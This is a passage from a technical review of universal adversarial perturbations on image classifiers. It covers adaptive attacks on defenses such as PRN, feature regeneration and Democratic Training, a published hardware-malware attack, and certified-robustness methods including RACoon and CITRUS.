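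In the earlier detection tests on CaffeNet's max-norm patterns, the detector correctly classified 97.8% of a test set in which half the images were perturbed, so it missed at most 4.4% of the perturbed images. If it detected the new pattern equally well, the full system's fooling ratio would be at least roughly 0.87 − 0.044, or about 0.83.

If an operator changed the system to reject flagged images, it would matter whether stronger perturbations are easier to detect. There is reason to doubt that they are. The pattern that defeated the PRN was within the same budget as the stored patterns. The detector also examines only what the PRN removes, so it may have little to detect when the PRN fails to remove a pattern.

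The two-pixel classifier from the section on fixed-perturbation tests, whose score is 3a + b, shows how this can happen. Suppose a detector takes as input the average that the defense subtracts from both pixels. The pattern (1, 1) raises that average by 1, which the detector may detect. The pattern (1, −1) doesn't change the average, so the detector gets the same input as it would from the clean image, but the score still rises by 2 with or without the cleaning step. A real PRN is far more complicated, and only an attack on the full system would show whether it has the same weakness.

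The informed attacks on other detectors had mixed results: Goel's evaded the correlation detector, while HyperNeuron roughly halved the attacker's success rate.

### Secrecy as a defense

Secrecy may work for an operator whose software nobody else can inspect. But it helps any add-on defense equally, so it isn't a reason to prefer the PRN.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because the method for building a PRN is public. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could compute some universal perturbations with the DeepFool loop, use them to train a substitute PRN, and then compute new perturbations through it. Nobody seems to have tested whether these transfer to a secret PRN. They plausibly would, since PRNs trained for VGG-F and CaffeNet can replace each other with only a small loss in performance.

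An attacker who can send pictures to the deployed system can also try several candidate patterns and keep the best. A per-image attack requires new trials for every picture, whereas a universal attacker runs the trials once and uses the chosen pattern on all later pictures.

### Secondary attacks on feature regeneration

The same kind of attack did less well against feature regeneration, which repairs activations inside the classifier. After 600 passes, the DeepFool loop reached a fooling ratio of 0.42 on CaffeNet. Borkar and colleagues compare this with 0.87 for the PRN, but they had prepared their defense for the attack. After training the regeneration units on stored patterns, they computed new patterns through the defended network and trained the units on those too. The 0.42 was measured after this second round of training, which the PRN did not have.

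The gap between 0.42 and 0.87 therefore reflects both the design and the retraining, and retraining could account for much of it. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to attack the regeneration units before their second round of training and a PRN after a second round. The transfer tests weakly suggest that the units need retraining, since patterns computed through regeneration on one network usually did more damage to other defended networks than ordinary patterns did.

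A fooling ratio of 0.42 is still quite damaging. With units trained only on stored patterns, CaffeNet labels about 56% of clean images correctly. If the retrained version does as well on clean images and the attack changes right and wrong labels equally often, accuracy falls to about 32%, compared with 54.2% under stored patterns. Wrong labels probably change more easily, so the true accuracy is likely somewhat higher.

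The results on ResNet-152 look much better. Under a stochastic PGD attack with a budget of 10, the defended network was 73.1% accurate, about six points below the undefended network's accuracy on clean images. Borkar and colleagues don't give the retrained network's clean accuracy, so some of those six points may be due to retraining. They had also trained the units on stochastic PGD patterns, computed on both the bare network and the defended one. An attacker could use a different algorithm, and the units might do worse against a kind of pattern absent from both rounds of training.

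Feature regeneration starts as a way to repair the features of a frozen classifier, but once it is retrained on attacks against itself, it is closer to a hardened network in which only the added units learn. This may well be a good way to harden a network, since the units have up to 90% fewer weights than the classifier. But the fair comparison is then with adversarial training, not with a PRN that was never retrained in the same way.

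### The comparison with shared adversarial training

Borkar and colleagues make that comparison, and their 73.1% is at least nine points above the two adversarially trained ImageNet networks they attacked in the same way. The 72.7% they list for shared adversarial training is almost certainly not an accuracy under attack, so it shouldn't be read as a near tie.

They had no public implementation of shared adversarial training to test, so they took the number from Mummadi and colleagues. Mummadi and colleagues give no ImageNet accuracy under a universal attack of fixed size, but they recommend a network with 72.74% accuracy on clean images as a good trade-off. That network is a wide ResNet-50 rather than a ResNet-152, and it distinguishes 200 classes rather than 1,000.

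The comparison therefore can't show which defense is better, because it compares one method's accuracy under attack with another's accuracy on clean images, for different networks and tasks. The smallest universal pattern found to cause 75% errors on the shared network had a size of 25.64. At a budget of 10, that network's accuracy under the same attack should be between 25% and 72.74%, but neither paper gives the value.

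### New attacks on Democratic Training

The earlier results for Democratic Training, which fine-tunes a network on low-entropy images, used patterns computed before the repair. Sun and colleagues also reran the original attack on six repaired networks, with the same settings and target classes. The table shows the share of images that the patterns pushed into the target class and the accuracy under attack.

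| Network and data | In target class: before repair | In target class: repaired, stored patterns | In target class: repaired, new patterns | Accuracy: repaired, stored patterns | Accuracy: repaired, new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 61.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 54.9% | 49.1% |
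| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% | 89.4% | 65.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 objects | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% | 71.5% | 38.5% |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 78.6% | 55.9% |

On average over these six networks, stored patterns push 2.6% of images into the target class after the repair, and new patterns push 23.6%. With the new patterns, accuracy drops from 66.5% to 48.6%. Testing only with stored patterns therefore understates the attack's success rate by a factor of about nine. The repair still helps, since the same attack sends 77% of images to the target class on undefended networks.

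The figure for new patterns may still be too low, because Sun and colleagues kept the original attack's settings and a repaired network may require a longer search. On the ImageNet ResNet50, stochastic PGD reached 16.5%, compared with 11.5% for their main attack. A generator network reached only 1.1%, so testing with it alone would have made the repair look almost perfect.

They also designed an attack specifically for this defense. The attack's loss includes the entropy of a deep layer as well as the probability of the target class. The repaired network has learned to resist images that produce low entropy, so an attacker would want a pattern that reaches the target class without lowering the entropy. The entropy term plays the same role as the detector term in the objective above, although this defense has no detector.

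### What stronger attacks on hardened networks would add

Any gradient attack on a hardened network is already adaptive, so the remaining question is whether the attackers searched hard enough.

Mummadi and colleagues strengthened their attack for testing. Each step is 2.5% shorter than the one before, and together the steps add up to four times the budget. On CIFAR-10, they ran 200 steps, which shrink from about 10% of the budget to less than 0.1%, so the search ends with fine adjustments. On the ImageNet subset, they ran only 20 steps, which shrink from 25% of the budget to 16%. With a budget of 25, the last step still moves pixel values by about 4, so the search can easily miss the most damaging pattern.

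They find the smallest successful budget by repeated halving, starting in the middle of the range from 0 to 255. After a success the search moves to the lower half of the remaining range, and after a failure to the upper half, so ten attempts narrow the answer to about 0.25. The search can't recover from an unlucky failure. If the attack at 63.75 happens to fail, the answer will be above 63.75 even if a pattern of size 45 would have worked. This may be how one of their CIFAR-10 networks got the implausible figure of 93.3. Several random starts at each budget would make such failures rarer.

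The search also provides a useful check on the attack itself, because it raises the budget until the attack succeeds. If the attack still fails when the pattern is large enough to hide the picture, the attack must be broken. A test at a single budget of 8 or 10 can't reveal this.

Stronger attacks could lower some of the published accuracies more than others. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network is 45.8% accurate under per-image PGD. If that is close to its worst case, no universal attack of the same size can push its accuracy much lower. The universally trained network is only 17.2% accurate under per-image PGD, so confidence in its 91.8% accuracy under universal attack depends more on how strong that attack was.

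### Noise inserted behind the defense

All the attacks described so far add the pattern to the image before the defense receives it. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) describes malware that adds it later, inside the chip that runs the classifier, so a cleaning network or detector at the input would receive an image without the pattern.

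The malware never adds the pattern to the image directly, since about 150,000 extra additions on the main processor might attract attention. It relies on the fact that convolution is additive: filtering the image and the noise separately and summing the results is the same as filtering their sum. In memory, the malware places each row of noise after the matching row of the image. It then repeats each row of the filter and doubles the filter's vertical step. Take one column of an image with values i₁ and i₂, noise n₁ and n₂, and filter weights w₁ and w₂. The chip computes

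w₁i₁ + w₁n₁ + w₂i₂ + w₂n₂ = w₁(i₁ + n₁) + w₂(i₂ + n₂),

which is the output for the perturbed image. The trick doubles the number of multiplications in the first layer. Sadi and colleagues expect this to go unnoticed, because such chips skip multiplications by zero and their workload varies from picture to picture anyway. The stored pattern takes up only about 74 kilobytes.

They report that one pattern changed between 84.2% (ResNet-50) and 90.8% (AlexNet) of labels across four networks. These rates are surprisingly high, more than twice the average for DeepFool-loop patterns in the earlier transfer tests, though those patterns were slightly smaller. The networks had no defense. The claim that the attack bypasses the PRN is inferred from where the noise enters and was not tested with a PRN in place. They demonstrated the hardware only in simulation.

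This argument depends on where the malware adds the noise. A PRN is itself a convolutional network and would probably run on the same chip. If the malware altered the first convolution it met, it would add the noise before the PRN, which could then remove it. To bypass the PRN, the malware has to alter the classifier's own first layer instead. Even then, it bypasses only defenses that act on the input. Regeneration units, hardened weights and the activations that HyperNeuron monitors all come after the point where the noise enters.

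The attacker also needs enough control of the machine to change the code it runs, and someone with that much control could often replace the classifier's answer outright. A universal pattern has the advantage of requiring no knowledge of the particular network, while attacks that flip bits in the weights usually require it. Protecting against this attack mainly means securing the computer.

### Who has tested what

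Independent adaptive tests are scarce. For feature regeneration, Democratic Training, HyperNeuron and the correlation detector, the known informed attacks come from researchers who helped to build the defense. These researchers have less reason than a rival to keep looking for a stronger attack once one fails. The outside attacks on the PRN and the high-level guided denoiser both come from Borkar and colleagues, who were proposing an alternative defense. Their attack on the denoiser was too weak to find its worst case, as the transferred patterns showed.

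No one appears to have published a universal attack designed with knowledge of TwinNet, the PRN together with its detector, or the purifiers NRP and DiffPure, though such tests may exist.

Outside researchers have scrutinized training methods slightly more, because anyone who retrains a network has to compute new perturbations to test it. Mummadi and colleagues ran their own version of fictitious play and got about the same balance of clean accuracy and robustness as Pérolat and colleagues reported. Benz and colleagues' version of universal adversarial training came within two percentage points of the original's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

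Sun and colleagues also tested feature regeneration independently, though apparently not with an adaptive attack. They added it to their own networks and attacked them with targeted patterns. Only 1.1% of images ended up in the target class, and clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points, but accuracy under attack averaged 46.8%. The undefended networks classify between 69% and 99% of clean images correctly, so the patterns still caused many errors, nearly all of them outside the target class. In Borkar and colleagues' tests with fixed perturbations, regeneration had brought accuracy to within a few points of its clean level.

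## Proofs that no universal perturbation of a given size succeeds

When an attack on a hardened network fails, a stronger attack might still succeed. A certificate guarantees that the network will correctly label at least a stated share of a given set of images, whichever single pattern within a size limit the attacker adds to all of them.

To make this exact, define an image's margin as the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The network labels the image correctly when the margin is positive. A certificate is a lower limit on

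min over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of (share of the n images for which xᵢ + v has a positive margin).

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, proposed the first method for calculating such a limit for an already trained network. They note that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for one image and a small network, so computing time can increase extremely fast as networks grow. Verifiers therefore calculate a lower bound, which is easier to compute but may be far below the true minimum.

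A universal attacker can do no more damage than one who chooses a separate perturbation for each image, so a per-image certificate also holds against universal attackers, but it is often too pessimistic. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) describes the simplest case, in which each of two images has a perturbation that fools the network, but no single perturbation fools it on both. A per-image verifier can certify neither image, so it guarantees an accuracy of 0, even though any universal perturbation leaves at least one image correctly classified.

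### Interval and linear bounds

As a simple example, suppose a network has one neuron, which turns its input z into h = max(0, z), a function called ReLU that is very common in image classifiers. The network labels an image "bright" if h is above 2 and "dark" otherwise. A bright image gives z = 3, a dark image gives z = 1, and the attacker's pattern adds the same amount v, between −2 and 2, to both values.

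Interval bounds give a range for each quantity in the network. For the bright image, z and h lie between 1 and 5, so the margin h − 2 could be as low as −1. For the dark image, z lies between −1 and 3 and h between 0 and 3, so the margin 2 − h could also be as low as −1. The verifier can therefore certify neither image. Interval bounds take little computation, but they don't record which v produces which value, and in a deep network this makes the ranges wider and wider.

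Linear bounds keep v in the formula. The bright image's z is always positive, so its margin is exactly 1 + v. The dark image's z can have either sign, and ReLU bends at zero, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that never falls below it. The line through the ends of the range is 0.75(z + 1). With z = 1 + v, the dark image's margin is at least

2 − 0.75(2 + v) = 0.5 − 0.75v.

### One shared pattern for the whole batch

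If each image can have its own v, these linear bounds are no better than the intervals, since each bound can reach −1. But the bright image's bound is positive unless v ≤ −1, and the dark image's is positive unless v ≥ 2/3. No single v meets both conditions, so a universal pattern can cause an error on at most one of the two images. Keeping v as a shared variable raises the certified accuracy from 0% to 50%.

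Zeng and colleagues apply this to real networks, where v has one value per pixel. They compute a linear bound in v for every image and every wrong class, then use a solver to find the v that leaves the fewest images certified. This search is a mixed-integer linear program, whose yes-or-no variables record whether each image is certified and which wrong class comes closest to outscoring the correct one. With 100 images and ten classes, the program has 1,000 of these variables, however large the network is. An exact description of the network could need one per neuron for each image.

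They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The table shows certified accuracies for some of their networks, averaged over three runs with 100 images each.

| Dataset and network | Training | Budget | Per-image certificate | Shared-pattern certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | Ordinary | 4 | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| MNIST, small | Ordinary | 8 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
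| MNIST, four-layer | PGD, budget 32 | 32 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| MNIST, large | PGD, budget 32 | 16 | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| MNIST, large | PGD, budget 32 | 32 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller ResNet | PGD, budget 8 | 3 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger ResNet | PGD, budget 8 | 1 | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, larger ResNet | PGD, budget 8 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Sharing the pattern adds as many as 13 points. It adds nothing when the linear bounds are so loose that they allow every image to fail under the same pattern. The bounds become this loose sooner in larger networks, probably because each extra layer adds error to them.

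### From a batch to all images

A certificate for 100 images does not directly cover the images the network will meet later. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − ξ, accuracy on the whole image distribution under any pattern in the budget is at least the batch's certified accuracy minus t, where

(1 + 4t) · ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) · ln(1/ξ).

The proof works like the margin of error in an opinion poll. Some pattern v* does the most damage on the whole distribution, and v* does not depend on which images the tester draws. The share of certified images under v* in a random batch is therefore unlikely to exceed the share in the distribution by more than t. The batch's certificate is a minimum over all patterns, so it is no higher than the batch's share under v*. Subtracting t from the certificate gives a lower bound that is likely to hold for the whole distribution under any pattern.

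At 90% confidence, t is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 points for 1,000. For the four-layer MNIST network with ordinary training and a budget of 6, a batch of 1,000 images guaranteed an accuracy of 84.73%. Adding t back implies that the batch's own certified accuracy was about 88%, compared with an average of 78.7% for batches of 100. Larger batches tend to give better certificates because a single perturbation has to work on more images at once. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the batch.

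### Choosing the bounds together

Zeng and colleagues compute each image's linear bounds separately, and only then require all the images to share the same perturbation v. Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, chooses the bounds jointly. When a ReLU's input z can be positive or negative, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on the ReLU, so the verifier can choose the slope α. The best slope for certifying one image alone may not be the best for ruling out a perturbation that fools several.

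RACoon adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to raise a weighted average of the images' margin bounds. If some weighted average is positive for every v, the margins can't all be negative at once. In the one-neuron example, weights of 3/7 and 4/7 give

3/7 · (1 + v) + 4/7 · (0.5 − 0.75v) = 5/7.

The two images need opposite shifts, so v cancels, and at least one margin is always 5/7 or more.

A batch of 20 images has over a million subsets that a pattern might fool together, so RACoon refines the bounds only for small subsets of the images closest to being certified. The gain varies between networks. On batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, for a small network trained on interval bounds and a perturbation size of 6, the per-image method and the method of Zeng and colleagues both certified 17%, while RACoon certified 39%. For a PGD-trained network and a perturbation size of 3, the per-image method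 certified 21%, the method of Zeng and colleagues 26%, and RACoon 29%. RACoon took less than 12 seconds per batch.

### Training a network for the certificate

Verifiers get much better results on networks trained to be easy to certify. The usual way is to train on a loss calculated from interval bounds:

log(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l)),

where l is the lower bound on the correct class's score, uᵢ is the upper bound on the score of wrong class i, and the sum runs over all wrong classes. Because interval bounds are loose, the network also learns to resist outputs that no perturbation can produce, which lowers clean accuracy. An earlier method called SABR reduces this loss of accuracy. It finds a damaging perturbation for each image with PGD and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it.

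Xu and Singh adapt SABR to universal perturbations in a method called CITRUS. For each batch, the trainer takes these steps:

1. For each image j, run PGD to find a damaging perturbation vⱼ of size at most ε − τ.
2. Add vⱼ to every other image i in the batch, but not to image j itself.
3. Compute the interval loss for image i over the box of all perturbations within τ of vⱼ.
4. Add up these losses and update the weights.

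The main idea is to leave out each image's own perturbation. It comes from the bounds in the theory section, which limit the attacker to perturbations that fool at least k images. Xu and Singh set k to 2. Any perturbation that fools both image i and another image j is in the set that fools j. Training on image i with the other images' perturbations therefore targets those that could be part of a universal attack and skips those that fool only image i.

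The small boxes cover only part of each set, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust to universal perturbations. The proof comes from verifying the trained network with RACoon.

For each setting, the table compares CITRUS with the earlier method that had the highest certified universal accuracy. TAPS, another earlier method, combines interval bounds in the first layers with PGD in the rest. TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes.

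| Dataset | Budget | Best earlier method | Earlier: clean | Earlier: certified | CITRUS: clean | CITRUS: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | TAPS | 99.19% | 98.65% | 99.27% | 98.41% |
| MNIST | 76.5 | SABR | 98.75% | 95.37% | 99.04% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | TAPS | 79.76% | 66.62% | 83.45% | 66.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | TAPS | 28.98% | 24.71% | 35.62% | 26.27% |

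CITRUS mainly improves clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, its clean accuracy is 10.3 points higher than the best earlier result, 52.82% from TAPS. Certified accuracy changes by less than two points in all five settings and is slightly lower in two of them.

When Xu and Singh added each image's own perturbation back into training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. This supports their explanation that training on each image with its own perturbation lowers clean accuracy considerably.

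CITRUS is slow to train because each image passes through the network once for every other image in the batch. On one graphics card, with batches of only five, training took about 20 hours for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 and 60 hours for TinyImageNet, which is four to five times as long as SABR took.

The certified figures are also averages over groups of five images, and each group has its own worst pattern. An attacker who had to use one pattern for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would be much more restricted, so the true universal accuracy is probably higher than 39.88%.

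### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

Low certified accuracy doesn't mean that an attack exists. Xu and Singh report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 of 0.0% for PGD training, 0.87% for universal adversarial training and 1.51% for its class-wise version. In the earlier attack experiments, networks trained these ways kept between 86% and 95% accuracy at the same budget. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, and neither attacks nor current verifiers can narrow that range much.

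The table shows the certified accuracy of networks tested by Zeng and colleagues, and the same networks' lowest accuracy under three universal attacks. They present the results as CIFAR-10, but clean accuracies of 96% to 99% suggest that the images were from an easier dataset, such as MNIST.

| Training | Budget 16: certified | Budget 16: under attack | Budget 80: certified | Budget 80: under attack |
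|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 98.6% | 0% | 26.5% |
| PGD | 30.7% | 98.8% | 0% | 95.1% |
| Universal, PGD variant | 29.0% | 98.9% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Interval bounds | 95.7% | 98.6% | 40.7% | 94.8% |

At a budget of 80, the ordinary and PGD-trained networks both have a certified accuracy of 0%, although the attacks ruin the ordinary network and barely affect the PGD-trained one. Zeng and colleagues suggest using certificates to compare defenses, but this can mislead when some networks are easier to verify than others. Training on interval bounds makes a network much easier to verify, which explains at least part of the lead that networks trained this way have in certified accuracy.

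A certificate also covers patterns that no attack algorithm produced. Zeng and colleagues tampered with a network's training data so that a faint pattern of size 5 became a hidden trigger for a chosen label. The certified accuracy collapsed before the allowed perturbation size reached 5, as it must if the certificate is valid, because the trigger works at that size.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, CITRUS guarantees about 40% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is about 32 points below that of ordinary training. Class-wise universal training loses about one point of clean accuracy and has stayed above that 40% in every universal attack tried so far, though it has no guarantee.

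### Newer verifiers and how far they scale

A verifier can tighten a certificate by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. In the one-neuron example, the certificate is loose because the verifier doesn't know the sign of the dark image's z. If z is negative, h is 0 and the margin is 2. If z is positive, the margin is exactly 1 − v. After the split, the verifier can prove the dark image safe for every v below 1, whereas with the straight line it could do so only for v below 2/3. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the order in which a verifier splits neurons matters a great deal.

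According to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the verifier RABBit uses branch and bound against universal perturbations, splitting on the sign of one neuron's input for one image. The paper introduces another verifier, SABRE, which splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's inputs in two runs of the network. On 817 problems, using data that included MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, SABRE solved more problems than methods that split individual neurons, and took less time.

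SABRE, however, certifies a different property: any two similar inputs produce similar outputs. The differences it splits on are small because the two inputs are close together. Two photographs that share a universal pattern may otherwise have nothing in common, so the technique may help less with universal perturbations, on which Fukuda and colleagues did not test it.

None of these verifiers has produced a universal certificate for a full-size ImageNet classifier. Zeng et al. and Banerjee and Singh both say their methods do not scale to ImageNet. CITRUS's largest test used a seven-layer network on TinyImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1, a tenth of the usual budget for universal attacks on ImageNet. Randomized smoothing, which takes a network's most common prediction over many noisy copies of each image, offers another kind of guarantee. This guarantee holds only with high probability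 and applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, and every prediction takes more computation.
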